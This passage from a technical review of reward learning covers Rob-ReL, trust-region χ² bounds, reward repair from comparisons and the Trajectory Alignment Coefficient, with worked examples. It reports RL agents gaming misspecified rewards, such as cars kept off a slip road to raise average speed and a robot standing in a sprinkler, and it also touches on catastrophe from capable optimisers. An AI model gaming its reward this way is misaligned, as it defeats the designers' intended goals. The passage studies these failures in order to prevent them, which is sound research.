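In the robot example, the intended penalty for a breakage is at least 4 if the careful policy is right in the office, and at most 15 if the fast policy is right in the warehouse. Suppose that in a third building the careful policy makes 8 deliveries and breaks nothing, while the fast one makes 17 with one breakage. The careful policy's regret is at most 5, reached when the penalty is 4, and the fast policy's is at most 6, reached when the penalty is 15. The careful policy therefore has the smaller maximum regret, but a robot that chose the fast policy with probability 5/11 and the careful one otherwise would have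 an expected regret of at most about 2.7.

In an earlier version of the paper, *On the Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025), each option is itself a reward. The best one is the centre of the feasible set, the reward whose greatest distance from any member of the set is smallest. The centre can lie outside the set. Suppose someone who is late drives at 100 km/h where the limit is 50. They might always drive that fast, or they might keep to the limit when they aren't late. Predicting 75 km/h for a day when they aren't late gives the smallest worst-case error, 25 km/h, although they wouldn't drive at 75 under either explanation. Candidate B is a similar compromise, since it isn't ideal under any of the three intentions.

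How much the centre helps depends on how the designer measures loss. If the measure is symmetric and satisfies the triangle inequality, the centre can reduce the worst-case error by at most half, because if two feasible rewards are a distance D apart, no choice can be closer than D/2 to both. Regret doesn't satisfy these conditions, so the improvement can be much larger. Lazzati and Metelli prove that in some cases the right choice has no regret, while an arbitrary feasible reward could lose the maximum possible return. The best choice also depends on the application, so a designer with two uses for a reward may need two rewards.

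### The guarantee and its conditions

Lazzati and Metelli also provide an algorithm, Rob-ReL, for estimating how much better one policy is than another under the unknown reward. It finds the largest and smallest differences in return across all feasible rewards and gives the midpoint as its estimate. The worst-case error is half the distance between the two extremes. With enough data, the algorithm's error will, with high probability, exceed this by no more than a chosen margin. The data it needs grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

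One example uses a small simulated road with three kinds of object, whose values to the driver are unknown. Six pieces of feedback, including one set of demonstrations, left the difference between two policies between −0.62 and 1.02. Because this range includes zero, it was still unclear which policy was better. Rob-ReL estimated the difference at 0.2, with a worst-case error of 0.82, and the true difference was 0.39. Relying on an arbitrary feasible reward could have led to an error of 1.64.

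In such a case, the designer can at least see from the calculation that the evidence is insufficient. If the worst-case loss is more than the designer can tolerate, they can collect more feedback or accept a weaker guarantee. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) compares how different kinds of feedback shrink the set of possible rewards. With a small budget, demonstrations shrink it a lot because each one imposes many constraints.

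The designer can use this approach without a prior or the true reward, but must know what the reward is for and how to measure the loss. The evidence must also be correct, because the guarantee holds only if the intended reward is in the feasible set. A written reward can provide evidence without a demonstration, as in the office and warehouse, if someone confirms that it leads to the right behaviour.

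If nobody checks, the guarantee can fail. The engineer's original penalty of 1 led to the fast policy in the office. Treating that policy as optimal would imply an intended penalty of at most 4, which rules out the manager's 10. Rob-ReL can allow for imperfect behaviour, but the designer has to specify how far from optimal it might be. Here, the feasible set would include the manager's reward only if the allowance were at least 6, which is the regret the engineer doesn't know about.

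## Bounding the loss against a trusted policy in traffic, epidemic and glucose control

Designers often have a policy that behaves acceptably, such as a controller in daily use or a model of how people drive. If they could guarantee that a new policy would do no worse than this trusted policy, they could train on an imperfect reward without much risk. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) showed how much can go wrong without such a guarantee.

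Pan and colleagues wrote nine faulty rewards for four simulated tasks: driving cars in traffic, setting social-distancing rules in an epidemic, giving insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes, and playing the Atari game Riverraid. Some rewards gave a goal the wrong weight, some replaced one measure of a goal with another, and some measured a goal in only part of the system. They trained agents with neural networks of different sizes on these rewards and scored the agents on the intended reward.

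Larger networks led to lower intended returns with five of the nine rewards. In four of those cases, the return fell abruptly at a particular network size because the agent switched to a different strategy, so results from smaller networks were of little use in predicting the drop. One of the Atari rewards did harm when the agent trained for longer, but not when the networks grew. A reward that works with a small or briefly trained agent may therefore fail with a more capable one.

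### Why blocking a slip road pays

In one traffic task, self-driving cars join a busy highway from a slip road. The specified reward uses the average speed of all cars instead of their average commute time. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slightly slowed the cars already on the highway. Larger networks stopped the self-driving cars on the slip road so that the highway traffic never slowed down.

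A made-up example shows how keeping a car from merging can raise the average speed. Suppose 19 cars are driving along 3 km of highway and one car is waiting to join. If it joins, all 20 travel at 24 metres per second and take 125 seconds. If it stays put, the other 19 travel at 30 metres per second and take 100 seconds, and the average speed of all 20, counting the stopped car, is 28.5. But the average commute is longer than if the car had joined once its commute passes ten minutes. This is because one stopped car in 20 can lower the average speed by at most a twentieth, but can lengthen the average commute without limit.

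The epidemic reward left out the political cost of restrictions. Larger networks tightened restrictions before there were clear signs of infection. This kept both intensive-care use and restrictions low on average, but people might not have accepted restrictions that early.

In the glucose task, Pan and colleagues adopted the preferences of a patient with little money, so the intended reward was the cost of treatment and the specified one was health risk. Later studies using the same simulator treat health as the intended reward and specify a reward that puts cost first. Whether a given formula is right therefore depends on whose preferences count.

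Pan and colleagues also tried using a trusted policy to detect bad ones. Their detectors measured how differently the trusted policy and a new policy would act in the states the new policy reached. On the epidemic task, three detectors ranked a bad policy as more suspicious than a good one 45%, 60% and 88% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Each fell below 60% on at least one of the five tasks.

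### Deriving the bound

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, derived a guarantee that requires the specified and intended rewards to have a positive correlation, r, on the steps the trusted policy takes. Average speed meets this condition when the trusted policy imitates human drivers, because higher speeds then go with shorter commutes. For the same pair of rewards, Pan and colleagues found a negative correlation over runs of their own agents. The correlation can therefore become negative as training changes the policy.

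The bound needs a measure of how far the new policy departs from the trusted one. Let μ₀ be the trusted policy's visitation distribution over states and actions, and μ the new policy's. Then

χ² = sum over all states and actions of (μ − μ₀)²/μ₀

This is zero if the two distributions are the same, and it grows quickly if the new policy often does something that the trusted policy rarely does.

Next, standardise both rewards by subtracting their average under the trusted policy and dividing by their standard deviation under it. Call the results X for the specified reward and Y for the intended one. Under the trusted policy, both have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The proof then takes four steps:

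1. Under the trusted policy, X − rY has an average of 0 and a variance of 1 + r² − 2r² = 1 − r².
2. Under the new policy, its average is therefore the sum of (μ − μ₀)(X − rY).
3. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this sum is at most the square root of the variance times χ², or √((1 − r²)χ²).
4. The new policy's average of X is its specified gain over the trusted policy, and its average of Y is its intended gain. So the specified gain minus r times the intended gain is at most √((1 − r²)χ²).

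Rearranging gives

intended gain ≥ (1/r) × [specified gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)]

with both gains in standard deviations. For example, if r = 0.8 and the specified gain is 1.5, a χ² of 4 guarantees an intended gain of at least 0.375. With a χ² of 9, the bound allows a loss of 0.375.

The same inequality shows that the specified gain can't exceed √χ². With r = 0.8, the guarantee is positive only if the specified gain is more than 60% of this maximum. With r = 0.2, it has to be more than 98%, so a weakly correlated reward rarely gives a positive guarantee.

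The right-hand side is zero for the trusted policy, so if training finds the policy that maximises it, that policy is at least as good as the trusted one. It may not be any better, and Laidlaw and colleagues construct tasks in which a policy improves both rewards but no policy makes the right-hand side positive. The bound limits the loss relative to the trusted policy, not the regret, so a policy guaranteed to be at least as good as the trusted one can still be far from the best.

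### A robot that breaks something every ten days

Suppose that under its trusted policy, the delivery robot makes 8 deliveries a day and breaks something once every ten days. A day has 100 steps, and each step results in a delivery, a breakage or neither. On these steps, the engineer's reward (−1 per breakage) and the manager's (−10) have a correlation of 0.74. The table shows the bound for two new policies, calculated from daily averages without discounting.

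| Policy | Deliveries a day | Breakages a day | χ² | Guaranteed change in intended return | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient | 10 | 0.1 | 0.005 | At least +1.3 | +2 |
| Fast | 12 | 1 | 0.104 | At least −5.9 | −5 |

The efficient and fast policies both score higher than the trusted policy under the engineer's reward, but the bound guarantees an improvement only for the efficient policy. Over three quarters of the fast policy's χ² comes from breakages, which are ten times as frequent as under the trusted policy.

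The bound gives no guarantee if the new policy does something the trusted policy never does. For example, if the trusted robot had never broken anything, the two rewards would correlate perfectly on its steps, but χ² would be infinite for the fast policy.

### Penalising where the agent goes

To use the bound in training, Laidlaw and colleagues subtract a penalty of λ√χ² from the specified return. In theory, λ should equal the specified reward's standard deviation times √(1 − r²), so the penalty is smaller when the specified reward correlates more strongly with the true one. They estimate χ² by training a second network to distinguish the new policy's steps from the trusted policy's.

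A common alternative, used to train language models, penalises differences between the two policies' actions in each state. This penalty is easier to calculate, but small differences in action can add up. In the glucose simulator, giving slightly less insulin each time eventually takes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty based only on actions can guarantee an improvement.

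The usual penalty also measures the difference between the policies by KL divergence. KL grows with the logarithm of the ratio between how often the new policy does something and how often the trusted policy does it, while χ² divergence grows with the ratio itself. If the new policy does something 1,000 times as often, the logarithm is only 6.9.

The table shows the median intended return over five training runs. Returns for traffic and glucose are in thousands. In the gridworld, a robot waters tomatoes, but it also gets the specified reward for standing in a sprinkler, where every tomato looks watered to it.

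| Task | Trusted policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on states and actions | Trained on intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.4 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Epidemic | −12.3 | −29.6 | −12.2 | −11.2 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, every policy was far worse than the trusted one. The χ² penalty prevented this. In traffic and glucose control, it achieved over 80% of the improvement from training on the intended reward, but only 11% in epidemic control.

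These results make all the penalties look better than they would in practice, because the researchers tried several values of λ and reported the one with the highest intended return, which a designer couldn't measure. For the χ² penalty on states and actions, the best λ was 0.2 times the specified reward's standard deviation in three tasks and 0.02 times in the epidemic task. The theory's formula gives 0.2 only if r is 0.98. The paper doesn't report r for any task, so we can't tell how well a designer who followed the formula would have done.

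The strongest penalty tested, with λ equal to the full standard deviation, should be safe for any positive r. But in the glucose task it led to a return of −113,000, well below the trusted policy's. The likely cause is an error in estimating χ² or in training, since the proof assumes both are exact.

### Estimating the correlation

A designer who doesn't know the intended reward can't calculate r directly. For a learned reward, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that r is at least 1 − ε if the average squared error on the trusted policy's steps is at most ε times the intended reward's variance. For a hand-written reward, the designer could ask the stakeholder to score a random sample of those steps and correlate the scores with the specified reward. The guarantee gets stronger as r rises, so the designer can safely use the low end of the estimate's confidence interval. The designer could also take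 the lowest plausible r from a posterior over intended rewards.

Rare events make this correlation difficult to estimate, as they do for EPIC. If the manager scores ten days of the robot's work, there is a 37% chance that the sample contains no breakages, in which case the estimated correlation would be 1. The engineer could add breakages from older records, weighted by how often breakages actually happen.

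### Stopping when the direction turns

A designer can stop training early instead of adding a penalty. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2023) worked out when to stop if the designer knows the largest possible angle θ between the hand-written reward and the intended one.

A policy's return is the sum of the rewards weighted by its visitation distribution, so each reward defines a direction in which that distribution should move. A training step raises the intended return if it moves within 90° of the intended reward's direction. If the specified reward's direction is at most θ from the intended one, any step within 90° − θ of the specified direction therefore raises the intended return. Early in training, the policy can move almost straight towards higher specified reward. Later, it reaches the limits of what any policy can do in the environment,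 and its steps have to turn away from that direction. Training should stop when the angle of the next step exceeds 90° − θ, which is 60° if θ is 30°.

This rule doesn't need a trusted policy, but θ is as hard to find as r. A cautious choice of θ may also stop training while the intended return is still rising.

### Repairing the reward with comparisons

A trusted policy can also help a designer find out what is wrong with a reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* presents Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), which repeats three steps:

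1. Train a policy on the current reward.
2. Pair its trajectories with the trusted policy's and ask a person which one they prefer in each pair.
3. Use the answers to fit a correction, which is added to the specified reward on each transition.

Training steers the policy towards behaviour that the reward function scores too highly, so comparing the trained policy with acceptable behaviour is a good way to find these errors. Either raising the preferred trajectory's reward or lowering the other's can correct a wrong ranking. PBRR penalises corrections to the preferred trajectory, which favours lowering the other's reward. When the specified reward already ranks a pair correctly, PBRR penalises corrections to both trajectories. These penalties fade over the rounds, in case the specified reward is too low for some behaviour.

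For example, the engineer's reward gives the fast day 11 and the careful day 8, but the manager prefers the careful day. The correction has to lower the fast day's total by more than 3. Reducing the reward for deliveries could do this, but it would also change the careful day's total, which PBRR is designed to avoid. PBRR therefore mainly raises the penalty for breakage, which must end up above 4. That is enough to choose between these two policies, but we can't infer the manager's own figure of 10 from this comparison.

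After two rounds of corrections, PBRR did much better than every alternative on three of the four tasks in the table and matched the best one in traffic. The alternatives included learning a reward from comparisons alone, fitting a correction without PBRR's penalties, and training with the kind of penalty Laidlaw and colleagues proposed. PBRR reached high returns with substantially fewer comparisons than the other methods that used them. It also kept its advantage when the trusted policy was an untrained network, so that policy only has to provide a useful contrast. But the tests had only three training runs per method, and a program that knew the intended reward made all the comparisons.

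The paper proves its regret bound for a version of PBRR that explores more. The bound on total regret over T rounds grows in proportion to √T, apart from logarithmic factors, so quadrupling the number of rounds roughly halves the bound on average regret per round. The proof assumes that a trajectory's intended return is a weighted sum of known features.

A separate theorem covers the version used in the tests. It shows that if the trained policy is the same in two successive rounds, it is at least as good as the trusted policy. By then, the person has compared the two policies' trajectories, and the corrected reward agrees with those comparisons. If the trusted policy were better, it would score higher under the corrected reward, so training would not have chosen the other policy. The theorem assumes perfect training, comparisons of every possible pair of trajectories, and a person who makes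 no mistakes and judges by regret. The simulated comparisons were noisy and based on returns, so the tests didn't meet these conditions.

### When the agent is extremely capable

The minimum of D/p bits in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* applies to an agent that knows its environment perfectly and maximises a fixed reward for outcomes. Here p is the agent's best average chance of bringing about any particular outcome. The designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes the agent will be able to bring about, so they need to specify roughly 1/p safe outcomes to make it likely that at least one is possible. This is why the minimum includes the factor 1/p.

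The proof treats the rewards for different outcomes as independent and also assumes that preferences are unrelated to what the agent can achieve. Under the paper's conditions, an agent is dangerous because it is competent, and one that acts at random is safe. This fits the pattern Pan and colleagues found, although their agents merely performed badly in simulations.

Whether the reward needs a prohibitive amount of information depends on D as well as p. If "safe" means an average intended reward of at least 0.5, and the paper's baseline for optimising an unrelated reward is 0.01, then D is 2.3 bits. If p is one in a million, the reward needs 2.3 million bits, or less than 300 kilobytes, which is manageable. The paper gets a prohibitive figure for a coding agent by assuming that one safe outcome takes terabytes to describe and that the plan needs millions or billions of them.

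The paper also proves that limiting optimisation can help. Some combination of a reward and a penalty for departing from an uninformed starting policy does better than the best uninformed policy, however few bits the designer can provide, as long as some of the best uninformed policies turn out better than others. But the theorem doesn't establish how strong the penalty should be, or that any penalty will work for a reward the designer has already written.

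The bound from Laidlaw and colleagues is more useful here because it applies to a given reward, provided the designer has a safe estimate of r. It doesn't contradict the catastrophe result, because an agent with a χ² penalty isn't simply maximising a reward for outcomes. But the penalty also prevents the agent from using strategies that the trusted policy never tries, and these may be the main reason for wanting a more capable agent.

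PBRR doesn't have this restriction, and its reward changes as people correct it through comparisons. Once the comparisons stop, the corrected reward is fixed. Training on it for longer did no harm in the traffic and epidemic tasks, but in the glucose task the intended return eventually fell.

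## Showing practitioners an alignment score

The comparisons people make to repair a reward can also be used to judge one without training an agent on it. Muslimani and colleagues do this with a score called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC). An expert ranks some trajectories from best to worst, and a program ranks the same trajectories by their return under the candidate reward. The TAC is 1 if the two rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

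The calculation goes through every pair of trajectories that the expert compared:

TAC = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that the expert and the reward put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X counts the pairs tied only under the reward, and Y those tied only in the expert's ranking. The score is Kendall's τ-b, a form of Kendall's τ that allows for ties. Without ties, it is (P − Q) divided by the number of pairs. A tie lowers the score less than a reversal does. If a reward agrees with the expert on two pairs out of three and ties the third, it scores 0.82, but if it reverses the third, it scores 0.33.

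The expert can also rank gambles, such as a 90% chance of a successful trip and a 10% chance of a crash. The earlier vehicle reward (10 for a success, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash) wrongly ranks this gamble above staying parked. It orders the other five pairs correctly, so the TAC is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

That one reversed pair makes the reward dangerous. If the expert had ranked only the three certain outcomes, the alignment score would have been 1. It would also be 1 with all four options if the reward for a crash were −100, because the gamble would then be worth −1. But even then, a car that crashed on one trip in twelve would earn more reward on average than a parked one.

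A reversed pair can also be harmless. Suppose the manager ranks the delivery robot's work on four days, and the engineer considers a penalty of 5 or 1 per breakage.

| Day | Deliveries | Breakages | Manager's return | Return, penalty 5 | Return, penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Slow | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Fast | 12 | 1 | 2 | 7 | 11 |
| Reckless | 12 | 3 | −18 | −3 | 9 |
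| **TAC** | | | 1 | 0.67 | −0.33 |

The penalty of 5 reverses the order of only the slow and fast days. The careful day still comes first, so the regret is zero if the robot can work in any of these four ways. The dangerous driving reward has the same score, so a practitioner needs to know which pairs are reversed as well as how many.

### Rankings in place of demonstrations

An expert can rank attempts at a task without being able to do it. For example, a manager who couldn't steer the robot can still say which of two days went better. The attempts can come from half-trained agents, and bad ones are useful for checking whether the reward penalises them. Once the expert has ranked a set of trajectories, a program can score any number of candidate rewards against that ranking, since calculating a return requires no training.

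Muslimani and colleagues advise choosing trajectories whose behaviour clearly differs. If the trajectories all come from one part of the environment, the score may miss faults elsewhere, as EPIC did with Mirage. For the Hungry Thirsty gridworld, they took four trajectories each from agents with low, medium and high scores on the task metric.

They then checked whether 12 trajectories were enough. They scored 54 rewards using small random sets of trajectories and compared these scores with those from 1,200 trajectories. The correlation (again Kendall's τ) averaged 0.828 for sets of 12, with a standard deviation of 0.105 between sets. Ignoring ties, this means that about one in twelve pairs of rewards came out in a different order with 12 trajectories than with 1,200. Sets of 25 did better, averaging 0.930 with a standard deviation of 0.036.

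This is encouraging, because a person can sort 12 trajectories with about 30 comparisons. But this test used the task metric to rank them, so the ranking contained no human errors, and the food and water never moved. A task with rare disasters would probably need more trajectories, or some chosen to include the disasters.

Potential-based shaping leaves the TAC unchanged if the two trajectories in each pair start from the same state, or from the same distribution of starting states. Different pairs can have different starting points. If the starting states within a pair differ, some potential will reverse the pair's ranking. Shaping can distort Episode Return Correlation in the same way.

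The theorem covers tasks that never end. In tasks that do end, adding a constant to every reward can change the score, just as it can change the best policy.

### Choosing between two rewards

Muslimani and colleagues ran a study with 11 reinforcement learning practitioners to test whether the score helps people choose between rewards. The participants first saw a domain expert's ranking of 12 Hungry Thirsty trajectories, with video clips, and could look back at both throughout. They then chose between two rewards at a time, in four rounds under each of three conditions. In one condition they saw only the rewards, in another they also saw each reward's TAC, and in the third they saw the TAC as well as a plot showing where each reward's ranking differed from the expert's.

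To decide which reward in each pair was better, the researchers trained agents with three algorithms and a range of settings and scored them on the task metric.

| What participants saw | Better reward chosen | Workload (1–7) | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards only | 65% | 3.19 | 661 seconds |
| Rewards and TAC | 93% | 1.96 | 334 seconds |
| Rewards, TAC and plot | 95% | 1.83 | 393 seconds |

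The improvements in choice and workload were statistically significant, but the differences in time were not after correction for multiple comparisons. The times also exclude ranking the trajectories, which a real expert would have to do.

With only the rewards, six of the 11 participants chose no better than chance. Three others made no mistakes, and they took less time without the score than with the score and plot. So the score mostly helped people who would otherwise have struggled. It saved them from working through the trajectories on paper. One participant commented that the trajectories already contained everything needed for a decision, but that going through them this way would be hard and slow.

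Most participants (73%) liked the version with the plot best. One said it showed which trajectories the reward ranked correctly and what behaviour it favoured. Two liked the score without the plot least, because it lacked detail. The plot hardly changed the accuracy of participants' choices, since the gap between 93% and 95% is about one choice in 44.

The researchers took the ranking from the task metric rather than from a human expert, and they used the same metric to decide which reward was better. The score therefore gave participants accurate information about the standard used to judge them. A person's ranking would contain mistakes and might reflect preferences that the metric leaves out.

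The choices were also easier than many real ones. In 11 of the 12 pairs, agents trained on the worse reward spent fewer than two of 200 steps fed, while those trained on the better one spent about 30 to 52. In all 11, only the worse reward gave the agent points for being hungry but not thirsty. A practitioner who knew to avoid this mistake could have got those pairs right without any score. But many of the experts who wrote rewards for this task made the same mistake, so help in spotting it automatically is still useful.

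### Tuning eight weights

Choosing between finished rewards is easier than writing one, so in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 other practitioners to tune a reward for Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that has to land between two flags. The reward is a weighted sum of eight features. Four are changes from one step to the next in distance from the pad, speed, tilt and the number of legs on the ground. The other four are side-engine use, main-engine use, crashing and landing safely.

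This time the preferences came from one of the researchers, who watched 148 pairs of video clips and chose the better clip in each. Participants reviewed 15 of the pairs. Whenever participants in either group changed a weight, they saw the new return of each trajectory in every pair. Six participants also saw the TAC, while the five in the control group did not. The control group could have counted the reversed pairs themselves, so the study tests whether summarising the count in one number helps.

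The researchers trained agents on each participant's final reward and measured how often the agents landed with at least one leg on the pad. The average success rate was 63% for the group with the score and 20% for the control group. The group with the score also reported a lower workload, 2.81 out of 7 compared with 4.07. Participants made an average of 44 adjustments with the score and 50 without it.

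The averages hide how uneven the results were. The control group's average success rate and its standard error are both 0.20, which is what one complete success and four complete failures would give. The individual results show almost exactly that:

| TAC of final reward | Saw the score | Landing success | Adjustments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | No | 0% | 79 |
| 0.41 | No | 0% | 54 |
| 0.42 | Yes | 0% | 16 |
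| 0.61 | No | 0% | 21 |
| 0.62 | Yes | 100% | 5 |
| 0.64 | No | 99% | 86 |
| 0.68 | No | 0% | 8 |
| 0.73 | Yes | 17% | 55 |
| 0.75 | Yes | 60% | 19 |
| 0.76 | Yes | 100% | 80 |
| 0.81 | Yes | 99% | 89 |

The difference in success has a p-value of 0.042 in a one-sided test, which checks only for an improvement. A two-sided test would give about 0.08. The group with the score also rated its experience with reward design slightly higher, at 5.8 compared with 5.0 out of 7, and with a sample this small, experience may explain some of the difference in success. The result is promising but needs to be repeated with more people.

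### When the score and the policy disagree

The three lowest-scoring rewards contain obvious mistakes. One gives the agent 20 points for crashing, and the other two reward it for moving away from the pad. The TAC is good at exposing errors like these.

The score is much less reliable for the rest. The rewards with TAC scores of 0.61, 0.62, 0.64 and 0.68 led to success rates of 0%, 100%, 99% and 0%. The 0.68 reward is very similar to the 0.62 one. Both give 10 for a safe landing and −10 for a crash, and they use the same weights for distance and leg contact. But the 0.68 reward also subtracts 0.1 per step for each engine that fires, and it penalises tilt more heavily. Firing both engines for 50 steps subtracts 10, which cancels out the reward for a safe landing. This may be why its agents never landed on the pad.

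The reward with a score of 0.73 gives 1,000 for a safe landing and nothing for anything else. It ranks most pairs of trajectories correctly, but an agent gets no feedback until it happens to land safely, and no extra reward for landing on the pad. Either problem could explain the 17% success rate. The TAC can't detect the lack of early feedback, because it measures how a reward ranks trajectories, not how easily an agent can learn from it.

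Lunar Lander's standard reward has a TAC of only 0.62, yet every evaluated landing was successful. One likely reason is that the expert also ranked failures, for example preferring a quick crash to a long hover followed by a crash. A reward can misorder many pairs of failures without changing which policy is best.

Muslimani and colleagues see an advantage in the TAC's ability to distinguish rewards with the same best policy, because performance during learning can matter too. For example, if the robot never discovers the careful policy, a penalty of 5 will make it choose the fast policy over the slow one, even though the manager prefers the slow one. But someone who cares mainly about the final policy should give more weight to the pairs that could change it.

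The score can also measure how similar two rewards are, with one reward's ranking in place of the expert's. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor used it to compare learned rewards with the known reward in three simulated tasks. Their method had the highest TAC in two of them. In one of those, making a humanoid stand, it scored 0.63 and no other method exceeded 0.36. In the third task, running, it scored 0.60 and the best alternative scored 0.88.

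### Filtering candidates before training

A score that can be computed without training an agent is most useful when training is slow. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, a production-standard racing agent takes about ten days to train. The system uses a language model to generate many candidate rewards, scores them with a version of the TAC, and trains agents only on the best. A second model, which can process video, supplies the preferences by comparing agents from earlier rounds. No person has to rank anything, but any bias in the second model's judgement affects both which rewards are used for training and which agent is chosen as the winner.

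This version ranks trajectories by average reward per step because they differ in length. That suits a long race, but could be misleading in a task that ends on success. An agent that earns 1 per step for ten steps and then finishes has a higher average but a much lower return than one that earns 0.9 per step for a hundred steps.

### Training a reward to maximise the score

Since people needed dozens of adjustments, Muslimani and colleagues also had a program find the weights. The TAC itself is unsuitable for this because it changes only when a pair switches order, so a small change in the weights usually has no effect. Their alternative, Soft-TAC, changes smoothly:

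Soft-TAC = average of y × tanh(α(G₁ − G₂))

G₁ and G₂ are the returns of the two trajectories in a pair, and y is 1 if the expert prefers the first and −1 otherwise. The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1, so when the reward separates a pair by a wide margin, the pair contributes nearly 1 if the ranking is correct and nearly −1 if it is wrong. The larger α is, the smaller the margin needed to reach these values. As α goes to infinity, Soft-TAC approaches the ordinary TAC for pairs without ties.

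The usual method of fitting a reward to preferences minimises cross-entropy, a loss that keeps growing as the reward contradicts the expert's ordering of a pair by a wider margin. If this margin is 5 and α is 1, the gradient with respect to the difference in returns is 0.99 under cross-entropy and 0.0002 under Soft-TAC. Soft-TAC therefore nearly ignores the pair, which is sensible if the expert made a slip, but if the expert was right, it may never correct the reward. This could be a serious drawback when a few pairs involving disasters contradict many ordinary ones.

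Muslimani and colleagues prove that Soft-TAC tolerates random mistakes in the expert's answers. The loss for a pair is L = 1 − y × tanh(α(G₁ − G₂)), and reversing the answer changes it to 2 − L. If the expert answers wrongly with probability q, the expected loss is therefore

(1 − q)L + q(2 − L) = (1 − 2q)L + 2q

As long as q is below one half, this is smallest when L is smallest, so the mistakes don't change which answer is best. This still holds if q varies between pairs, provided that some reward ranks every pair as the expert truly would.

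The proof applies in the limit of infinite α, where the loss has no gradient for a learning program to follow, but the experiments used α = 1. The proof also assumes that mistakes are random, so it doesn't cover an expert who consistently misjudges one kind of behaviour.

In Lunar Lander, the researchers fitted ten sets of weights with Soft-TAC and ten with cross-entropy. Agents trained on the Soft-TAC rewards landed on the pad 70% of the time, compared with 50% for cross-entropy, a difference that could easily be chance. The Soft-TAC rewards did about as well as those from participants who saw the score, and significantly better than the control group's. All 20 fitted rewards had a TAC of at least 0.80, compared with 0.62 for the standard reward, but agents trained on the standard reward succeeded every time, so the higher scores didn't lead to better policies.

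For two other simulated tasks, Reacher and Hopper, the program fitted neural networks to ratings from six or seven people. Soft-TAC performed similarly to cross-entropy or somewhat better, but far worse than training on the true reward. In Hopper, the average returns were 1,011 for Soft-TAC, 991 for cross-entropy and 2,540 for the true reward.

### Driving styles in Gran Turismo 7

The largest test used Gran Turismo 7, a realistic racing game. For fast driving, the program learned only the weight on progress along the track and left the other weights unchanged. The 1,429 preferences came from lap times, not from people. Soft-TAC set the weight at about 7 and cross-entropy set it at 0.5, while the default is 1. Across 552 cars, the average best lap took 270.7 seconds with Soft-TAC, 277.7 with cross-entropy and 276.0 with the default reward.

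The two learned rewards had almost the same TAC, 0.97 and 0.965, despite a seven-second difference in lap time. The weight on speed can keep growing after nearly all the pairs are in the right order, which makes speed more important relative to the rest of the reward. A practitioner who saw only the two scores would have had little reason to prefer the better reward.

For races against other cars, people ranked videos from most aggressive to most timid, giving 118 preferences. The program used these to learn weights for overtaking and collisions. The aggressive Soft-TAC agents had about 24 collisions per race, compared with 9 for agents trained with the default reward and 1 for the timid agents. The method captured the style people had asked for, but the aggressive agents left the track more often than the default agents and didn't finish in a better position.

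The timid rewards had negative scores, around −0.27 with Soft-TAC, so they disagreed with the experts on most pairs. But the agents trained on them were clearly timid. The program could not set weights below zero, and the weight for overtaking ended at exactly zero. It may therefore have been unable to match the experts' ranking, although it could still discourage collisions. For every reward, the researchers also used how timidly the trained agents drove to choose which ones to evaluate. In Lunar Lander, by contrast, agents often failed even though their rewards had fairly good scores.

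### A score without a margin of error

Participants in both user studies saw the TAC as a single number, with no indication of how much it might change with other trajectories or a second opinion from the expert. A rough margin of error is easy to calculate. If the pairs are independent and there are no ties, a reward that agrees with the expert on a share p of n pairs has a score of 2p − 1, with a standard error of

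2√(p(1 − p)/n)

A reward that gets 12 of 15 pairs right scores 0.6, with a 95% interval from about 0.2 to 1. With 148 pairs, a score of 0.62 has an interval from about 0.50 to 0.75. Seven of the 11 Lunar Lander participants had final scores between 0.61 and 0.76, so many of the differences between them are too small to mean much.

This formula makes the interval too narrow when the same trajectory appears in several pairs. A ranking of 12 trajectories contains 66 pairs, and misjudging one trajectory can affect 11 of them. A better method is to draw 12 trajectories at random from the ranked set, allowing repeats, and recalculate the score, leaving out pairs that match a trajectory with itself. After a thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the scores gives an approximate interval.

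To compare two candidates, a practitioner should look at the pairs where they disagree. Suppose reward A gets 13 of 15 pairs right and reward B gets 11, so their scores are 0.73 and 0.47. If they disagree on four pairs, A is right on three and B on one. Four coin tosses give at least three heads 31% of the time, so the evidence for A is weak despite the large gap in scores. A display could show this three-to-one split next to the scores, with links to the four pairs of videos.

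Mistakes in the expert's answers also lower the score. If the expert reverses 10% of pairs at random, a perfect reward scores only 0.8 on average. The practitioner can estimate this rate by asking the expert about some pairs twice. If the expert makes mistakes independently 10% of the time, the two answers will differ 18% of the time (2 × 0.1 × 0.9). But people probably make more mistakes on close pairs than on obvious ones, and asking twice won't reveal a mistake the expert makes every time.

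To see how the score varies with the number of preferences, Muslimani and colleagues repeatedly drew 25, 50, 75 or 100 of the 118 racing preferences and recalculated the TAC for several rewards. The average score hardly changed with the sample size, and the standard error shrank as the samples grew. They conclude that the TAC is robust with few preferences. But a stable average is expected, because random samples of any size should give about the same score on average. A practitioner has only one sample, and its score can be far from the average. The racing study also didn't test whether people choose better when they can see how uncertain the score is.

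### Tests with a pass mark

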